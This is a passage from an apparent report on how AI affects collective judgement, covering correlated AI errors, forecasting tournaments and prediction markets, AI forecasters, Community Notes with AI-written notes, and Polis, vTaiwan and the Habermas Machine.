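| AI with a tenth of a person's error variance | 0.275 | 0.27 | 13 |

In the middle row, each individual is more accurate but the crowd is less accurate, because the AI's errors appear in everyone's estimate and don't average out. Each person still has a good reason to keep using the AI. In the bottom row, the AI is accurate enough to help both the individuals and the crowd. Shared AI advice can therefore improve or harm collective judgement. It does harm when the AI is wrong about something that people would otherwise have been wrong about in different ways. This is likely to happen with new kinds of danger, because there is little past experience to learn from.

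Most of the evidence so far concerns ideas. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people thought up ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those without ChatGPT all had different ideas, but 94 percent of the ideas from those who used it overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

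Choosing different models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of factual questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

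Science may be narrowing too. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but the range of topics they collectively studied was almost 5 percent smaller. As in the invented example, individuals gained while the group lost some of its variety. The study covers older kinds of AI as well as chatbots, and the narrowing may have happened because AI is easiest to use in subjects that already have plenty of data.

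One large experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues had more than 800 people suggest new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions. When many of those suggestions came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied but no better. The result may differ because participants saw AI's suggestions alongside other people's rather than asking a chatbot for the answer.

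People can have similar ideas without sharing errors. If everyone asks an AI for the boiling point of water, it is good that they all get the same answer. The brainstorming experiments show that AI can make people's output more alike, but they do not measure r for the judgements that matter here, such as officials' estimates of how dangerous a model is. The findings on models' mistakes are more relevant, and they suggest that a ministry which consults three different models gets fewer than three independent opinions.

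The way people use AI could matter as much as how accurate it is. Officials could write down their own estimates before they consult a model, which would preserve judgements it had not influenced. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI to help people compare and combine their own judgements. That would keep more of the variety in what people know, but if the AI also summarised everyone's views, a mistake in its summary would still reach the whole group.

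## Forecasting by crowds, experts and machines

Officials who write down their own estimates before consulting an AI can also check later how accurate those estimates were. Each estimate has to give the probability of an event that people will later agree did or did not happen. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from experts on politics and economics. The predictions were barely better than guesses, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Much of the research since then has been on finding people and methods that predict more accurately.

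### From a question to a score

A forecasting question must name an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. A prediction that an AI company will "go public soon" is too vague to score. In one contest, the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file a particular document with the US financial regulator before 15 March 2026. Good questions are hard to write, and Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 in that contest. Forecasters submit their probabilities before a question closes. The organisers combine these probabilities, then work out the scores once the answer is known.

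Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy more fully. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. An older version counts the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score. The table shows four people answering the same ten questions.

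| Invented forecasts | Five questions, four of which resolve "yes" | Five questions, one of which resolves "yes" | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Well informed | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |
| Underconfident | 60% | 40% | No | 0.20 |

The undecided forecaster is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. A good score also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones.

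Forecasters can expect the best Brier score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70 percent, and a worse one of 0.30 by stating 100 percent. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also best for forecasters who state their true beliefs but penalises misplaced confidence more. If an event happens, forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty for 1 percent is twice the penalty for 10 percent. The choice of score therefore matters most for unlikely disasters.

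### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers who made more than a million forecasts on nearly 500 questions about world affairs. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

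The project combined several methods and measured some of them separately.

| Method | What the project did | Measured gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Taught people in under an hour to start from how often similar events happen, and to avoid common biases | 6 to 11% over untrained forecasters |
| Teams | Let forecasters share information and argue online | 23% over people working alone |
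| Selection | Put the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", in teams together | About 50% over their own earlier accuracy |

These gains can't be added together. The researchers assigned people to training and teams at random, so there is good evidence that both caused gains. The effect of selection is less clear, because superforecasters also gained practice, status and motivated colleagues. Luck explains only a little of their success, since about 70 percent kept their superforecaster status from one year to the next.

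To combine the forecasts, the project gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It then "extremised" the result by moving it further from 50 percent. Suppose several people start at 50 percent, and each learns a different fact that justifies moving to 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who knew all the facts would be more confident. Extremising makes up for this:

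extremised forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Extremising raises the odds of a pooled forecast to a power, a. If a is 2.5, a forecast of 70 percent (odds of 2.33 to 1) becomes about 89 percent (8.3 to 1). This is correct if the group holds the equivalent of two and a half separate facts, each strong enough to move someone from 50 to 70 percent. If everyone has read the same report, their errors are correlated and a should be closer to 1. Tetlock and Gardner found that extremising did little for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew. Changing 70 percent to 89 percent improves the Brier score only if such events happen more than about 80 percent of the time, and worsens it if they happen less often.

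*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) traces the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent. The underlying study compared the project's best combined forecast with prices in a prediction market for intelligence staff, which seems to have had little trading. Part of the gap therefore came from how the two groups combined their judgements.

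### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. If the contract costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 80 percent likely expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Purchases push the price up, so the price serves as a running estimate of the probability. People who are more confident can bet more, so no organiser has to decide whose opinion counts most.

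Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the IARPA tournament to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities directly (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). Across 261 questions, the markets were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. However, after the researchers weighted and adjusted the team forecasts, these were more accurate than the markets. Markets are therefore a good way to combine judgements, but not clearly the best.

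Prediction markets work badly when few people trade, because one person can move the price a long way and correcting a mistake may earn too little to be worth the trouble. Yang and Sandberg also mention gambling laws and traders' impatience as obstacles. If money could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract with a 90 percent chance of paying a dollar in ten years is worth only about 55 cents today. A bet that humans will go extinct is worth even less, since nobody could collect the winnings.

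Someone might also trade at a loss to make an outcome look more likely. Yang and Sandberg cite theoretical work suggesting that this could make prices more accurate, because it gives informed traders more money to win. But those traders need enough money to counter the manipulator's bets. Before the 2012 US presidential election, one trader on the Intrade market lost almost $4 million betting on Mitt Romney. The bets helped keep Romney's price on Intrade above his price elsewhere. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi analysed the trades and thought manipulation was a plausible motive.

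### Government by markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to choose policies, a system he calls "futarchy" and sums up as "vote on values, but bet beliefs". Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, one market would estimate future welfare if the government adopted it, and another would estimate welfare if it did not. If the prices clearly favoured the policy, it would become law. Once the decision was made, the organisers would cancel all trades in the market whose condition wasn't met.

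Futarchy would separate the question of what people want from how to get it. It would also make people who are confidently wrong lose money. But even a well-informed market can favour the wrong policy, because its prices can reflect correlation rather than cause. For example, if a law on AI safety always reduced the risk of catastrophe, but governments usually passed it only after a serious AI accident, market prices could imply a higher risk with the law than without it.

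| Invented figures | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Risk of catastrophe with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 20% | 90% | 6% | 10% |
| No accident | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct market prices beforehand | | | 4.5% | 2.2% |

The law cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40 percent after an accident and by half otherwise. Yet before anyone knows whether there will be an accident, the correct market price for catastrophe is twice as high with the law as without it, because the law's passage would be a sign that an accident had happened. A government that followed the prices would reject a law that makes everyone safer.

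Hanson proposes keeping the markets open until just before the decision and letting officials trade too, so that prices reflect whatever the officials know. Another remedy is to decide a small share of cases at random and pay out only on those. That would break the link between the accident and the law, but few voters would want AI safety policy decided at random. Futarchy also depends heavily on the welfare measure. If the measure left out a remote risk of extinction, traders would have no reason to consider that risk.

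### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that makes it search for news, look up how often similar events have happened, and combine several attempts at an answer. In September 2026 such systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

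Luck has a large effect on the results of a single Cup. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that the spring Cup, in which an AI came third, had only about fifty questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the Cups to exhibition matches, although he works with a company that enters them.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the professionals is:

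100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20 points per question, as if the professionals had given 61 percent to each true outcome and the bots 50 percent. By summer 2026, the professionals led a team of ten bots by only 0.26 points per question, equivalent to 50.1 percent against 50. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a gap this small could easily be chance. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

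Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On its index, someone who always answers 50 percent scores 50, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, which is still far from perfect. The institute had announced in July that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It warned, however, that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that it had to adjust for differences between the questions.

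Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, which isn't how they normally work. It also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, which entrants can see for the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten the market price, and neither had the superforecasters. The market questions therefore can't yet distinguish good judgement from copying a good price, and this result isn't evidence that people forecast better than AI systems.

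All these contests use questions that somebody else has chosen and worded, and most have an answer within months. A government deciding whether to pause AI development needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions in tests about a year earlier. The institute's researchers are now testing whether AI can forecast causes and effects in Freeciv, a strategy game where, unlike in the real world, they can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

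AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that early in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. Alexander also reports that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which is stronger evidence than a single miss, since 5 percent events do sometimes happen.

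### Events that have never happened

Forecasters of existential risks have no past cases to count, and their forecasts may never be scored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to these risks because feedback comes too slowly and short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes are hard to find.

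The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. For questions about the most distant future, they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, which encourages careful thought now but may also favour conventional opinions.

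The institute's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these median estimates for the period to 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Many of the experts had chosen to study such dangers because they were already worried, which may have raised their estimates. The superforecasters had proved themselves on questions about the next year or so, when little usually changes, and may have given lower estimates out of a habit of expecting little change.

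*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. It suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. If so, deliberation may be least effective on the questions where forecasts are hardest to score.

Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97 percent. If it has not done so by then, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions like this one, all ending without disaster.

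*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the institute's scores for the short-term questions that had answers by 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172. Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

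The experts' accuracy about AI progress doesn't show that they are also right about extinction. They also expected faster progress in clean technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may simply expect technology to advance quickly, which happened to be correct for AI. The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

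Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events. A rule that assumes no change would miss the start of an intelligence explosion, even if it had been accurate until then.

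Policymakers may not need to know which group is right to decide that a good deal of safety work is justified. Even the superforecasters' figure, about a 1 in 260 chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, would be enough. The disagreement matters more for measures with large downsides, such as a long pause in AI development, which might be worthwhile if the risk is 3 percent but not if it is 0.38 percent.

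### Do governments use good forecasts?

Governments have tried forecasting systems several times, and poor accuracy has rarely been the main obstacle to using them. Hanson helped design a planned Pentagon market on political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003, a day after two senators attacked it as a way to bet on terrorism.

American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade from 2010. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared it with the agencies' own written reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. By this measure the market was more accurate, although the psychologist David Mandel replied that the method left it "too soon to tell". The agencies never made the market a regular part of their analysis, and it closed. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) mainly blame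 obstacles inside the bureaucracy. Analysts have little reason to welcome a rival product, particularly one that keeps a public record of who was right.

Britain started a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to *The Economist*. This shows that officials are willing to make forecasts, but there is little public evidence on whether ministers act on them.

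Experiments suggest that stating risks as numbers affects decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the risks described either in words or as numerical probabilities. Those who saw probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Training and regular scoring are both cheap and might correct this.

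A single probability is often not much use to a minister. As de Neufville points out, people making decisions also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. AI could answer such follow-up questions quickly and cheaply, and Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes forecasts on demand. Harford worries that officials who get their forecasts from a machine will miss the benefit of working them out. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. A ministry that replaced its forecasters with AI might therefore get equally accurate forecasts, but its staff might become worse at discussing them.

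## Tools for agreeing on facts and on decisions

A good forecast is of little use to a government if half the country rejects the facts behind it, or if people can't agree on what to do about it. Several online tools are designed to help people agree, mostly through bridging, or ranking statements by whether people who usually disagree with each other accept them. Community Notes, the largest, covers disputed facts, while Polis and the Habermas Machine cover opinions about policy.

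### How Community Notes works

Community Notes began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch on the social network Twitter, now X. When a post seems misleading, a volunteer can propose a short note that adds context and links to sources. Other volunteers rate the note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a formula that predicts each rating, which its designers introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022):

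predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general average, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a line of disagreement, f_u, by the note's position on it, f_n. This raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, and finds the values that predict them best. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting line closely matches the political divide, with left-leaning raters at the negative end.

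A note appears under the post if its quality, i_n, reaches 0.40 and it passes some further checks. A note favoured by only one side can fail to reach that threshold. Suppose 80 raters are at −1 on the line and 20 are at +1, all are equally lenient, and the general average is 0.3.

| Invented ratings | Helpful votes from the 80 on the left | Helpful votes from the 20 on the right | Share of all raters | Position (f_n) | Quality (i_n) | Shown? |
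|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan favourite | 80 | 0 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Note both sides accept | 60 | 15 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

Raters on the left give the partisan favourite an average of 1, so 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1. Raters on the right give it an average of 0, so 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0. Solving these gives a position of −0.5 and a quality of only 0.2. The note has more supporters than its rival, but its position explains most of their support. The two camps count equally in this example, although one is four times the size of the other.

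The formula also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that X in effect adds about nine ratings with no evidence of quality to every note, so the quality of a note with k real ratings is multiplied by k/(k + 9). The note that both sides accept would score 0.41 with its 100 ratings and still appear. With 50 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.38 and stay hidden.

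Because a note appears only if both camps accept it, a false note that everyone believed would be displayed, while a true note that one camp rejected would stay hidden. The displayed notes seem to be accurate on at least some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The hidden notes may be the bigger problem. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street Institute, found that between September 2025 and March 2026 X displayed 11.2 percent of human-written notes about celebrities and entertainment but only 5.7 percent of those about politics. This suggests that bridging is less likely to produce a correction on subjects where people disagree more.

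### Do notes stop false posts from spreading?

A note substantially reduces sharing once it appears, but it usually appears late. Using data from 2023, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a note reduced reposts by 46 percent after it appeared and by 11.6 percent over the whole life of a post. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared.

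*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that received a helpful note got it after more than 15 hours. The average delay was nearly 66 hours because some notes took much longer.

According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X displayed only 10 percent of proposed notes, and 30 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. Meta, which adopted X's formula for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, published 6 percent of its proposed notes. Laprevotte reports that Meta considered its system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

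These figures help explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the system. Suppose 9 percent of posts with a proposed note ever display one, as earlier research cited by Laprevotte found, and each displayed note reduces reposts by 11.6 percent. If all the posts are equally popular, total reposts of these posts fall by about 1 percent, which would be hard to detect.

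Notes may help least in a crisis. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in 2024. Only 10 percent received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours, which is too late to help someone decide whether to evacuate. If AI caused a sudden shock, false claims about it would probably spread just as quickly, and raters might be more divided over them than over claims about a storm.

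### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write Community Notes on X, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour as a way to get more notes without giving AI the final decision.

AI soon wrote many of the Community Notes on X. In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. By June, one AI writer built by X's Community Notes team wrote 52 percent. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers began contributing.

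The results of comparisons between AI and human writers depend on which notes they include. R Street found that X displayed 18 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. But AI writers choose their posts, and they have a strong incentive to choose ones where a note will succeed, because X bases their daily limit on their "hit rate". This is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500.

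Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes more helpful on average. Among neutral raters, the advantage was equivalent to about 10 percentage points. Yet X displayed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones.

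The AI notes probably did worse because they arrived later. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so a typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for a typical human note. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on quality (0.21 versus 0.18).

Community Notes is now mainly short of raters. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes rose by 59 percent while the number of ratings per note fell by 35 percent, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), so the total number of ratings rose by only about 3 percent. AI can write as many notes as X will accept, but human raters must still agree on a note before X shows it publicly. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes notes on all online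 content, and the shortage of raters would be a serious obstacle to that.

One way to ease the shortage is to publish notes on less evidence. Laprevotte suggests displaying a note once its support from each camp is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already displayed, and the opposition is no stronger. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have displayed 35,945 that X did not. Raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's formula displayed. When both methods displayed a note, the new rule was typically less than an hour faster, so it would mainly add notes rather than speed them up.

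Asking people to improve AI drafts has worked less well. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then rewrites in response to suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written in the first three months. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other notes, so they may still have been worth writing.

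When one AI writer produces half of the visible notes, a fault in its model could affect thousands of them, and raters might miss it if they trusted the sources the model draws on. X's AI writer learns from what raters have found helpful and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could steer the writer away from true corrections that one camp dislikes.

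Organised groups may also try to manipulate the ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated accounts could make some poor notes appear to have support from both sides, and X has since added countermeasures. Hiding good notes may be easier. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that organised raters could suppress the notes they targeted with almost no effect on others. The simulations left out some of X's defences, so they don't show how often this happens. But people would have more reason to try it during an election or a period of unrest, when corrections matter most.

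### Polis and the map of opinion

Polis applies bridging to questions without a correct answer, such as how to regulate a new industry. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They can't reply to one another, so provoking people is much less fun. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software turns the votes into a map of opinion.

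1. It records each vote as +1, −1 or 0 in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills gaps with the statement's average and drops people who have voted fewer than seven times.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of the difference between people as possible. People who vote alike end up close together on the resulting map.
3. It divides the map into two to five clusters, using the number that separates people most clearly.
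4. It scores each statement by how likely people in every cluster are to agree with it.

The score multiplies the clusters' estimated rates of agreement:

consensus = product over all clusters of (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. Suppose a debate about a taxi app has a cluster of 200 opponents and a cluster of 100 supporters. A proposal to ban the app gets votes from 190 opponents and five supporters, or 65 percent of everyone. A proposal to require insurance gets votes from 120 opponents and 60 supporters, or 60 percent. The ban scores 0.95 × 0.06, or about 0.06, while the insurance rule scores 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. Polis would therefore rank the insurance rule far above the ban, even though the ban would win a referendum.

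Participants can see the map while they vote, which may change what they write. Someone who wants to win over the other cluster has a reason to look for a proposal its members can accept. The score also shows what the clusters agree on without hiding their disagreement about the ban.

### What vTaiwan changed in law

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a public consultation process that volunteer programmers built for the Taiwanese government after the Sunflower Movement, a student-led protest in 2014. Its first big test, in 2015, was how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants soon split into a group that supported Uber and another, about twice as large, that opposed it. Both groups then wrote statements about matters such as passenger safety and insurance, and seven statements won almost universal support. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became digital minister,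 took these seven into talks with Uber and the taxi drivers, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018).

The government adopted most of the recommendations. Hung (2020) reports that taxis no longer had to be yellow, and that app-based taxis could pick up only passengers who had booked through the app. The conflict continued despite the agreement. In December 2016 the legislature passed a tougher law against unlicensed services, which the Taipei Times (2016) expected to make it hard for Uber to recruit or keep drivers. Uber returned in 2017 by working with car-rental companies, and the government changed the rules again in the following years. Drivers interviewed for *Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) felt that regulation had made their work legitimate but had also changed the job and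 restricted access to the platforms.

In 2016 vTaiwan also broke a deadlock over online alcohol sales, which merchants and child-protection groups had argued about for years. About 450 people produced recommendations in a few weeks, including payment by credit card and collection from convenience stores to make it harder for children to buy alcohol. The finance ministry's draft bill went to parliament by late April, but a new government took office in May and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

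By August 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, 80 percent of which had led to "decisive government action", according to its website. One result was a law that lets financial companies test new products on a small scale under supervision. The 80 percent figure probably overstates vTaiwan's influence, since the government might have acted on some of these issues anyway. Nearly all of the 26 issues concerned the digital economy. C.L. Kao, one of the volunteers' leaders, wanted the government to try vTaiwan on pensions and labour law, where far more people had something to lose.

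The people who run a consultation can also influence its result. They choose the question, write the opening statements and decide which later statements to reject, while the software selects which statements each person sees. *Sorting a Public?* examines how the algorithm, the moderators and the comments each contributed to the outcome of such a consultation. A map of opinion is not a fully neutral measurement, because it shows only opinions on statements that somebody thought to write and a moderator allowed.

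### The Habermas Machine

Polis can identify statements that people on different sides accept, but people have to write the statements. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained an AI, the Habermas Machine, to write them instead. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that public decisions should rest on reasons that free and equal people could accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*).

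A small group considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age, and each member privately writes an opinion. One language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members write criticisms of it, and the models produce a revised statement in the same way. The researchers had people rate many such statements and used the ratings to train the first model to write statements that groups liked and the second to predict individual preferences more accurately.

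The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. When participants compared the machine's statements with those by human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and fairer. Agreement within groups was on average about eight percentage points higher after the process than before it.

The 56 to 44 preference is modest, and the human mediators were study participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI mediates better than an expert. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that the practical advantage of AI is cost, because software could serve thousands of groups at once. The same paper reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements unexpectedly gave the minority more than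 its share. Some people would see this as protection for minorities, and others as bias.

Later work has mostly debated or extended the method rather than repeating the experiment. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus. On this view, people deliberate to understand and test one another's reasons, and a machine that rewards agreement might push them to agree on a statement before they have done so.

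Rewarding agreement can also favour bland statements. One of vTaiwan's seven consensus statements on Uber was "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime", which both sides could accept because it settled nothing. Others were more useful, such as a proposal to let drivers work for more than one fleet. A group discussing AI might agree that companies should develop it "responsibly" while still disagreeing about whether a given model is safe to release. One test of an agreement's content is whether anyone would have to change their behaviour because of it. Neither the 56 percent preference nor the rise in agreement measures that.

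People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This would be a particular problem for deliberations on AI policy, because AI's strongest critics might stay away and then reject the result.

Willing participants still need time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf, much like the automated negotiation Forethought describes. That would save time, but people who haven't heard the arguments have no reason to change their minds, so their representatives might reach an agreement that the people themselves would not support.

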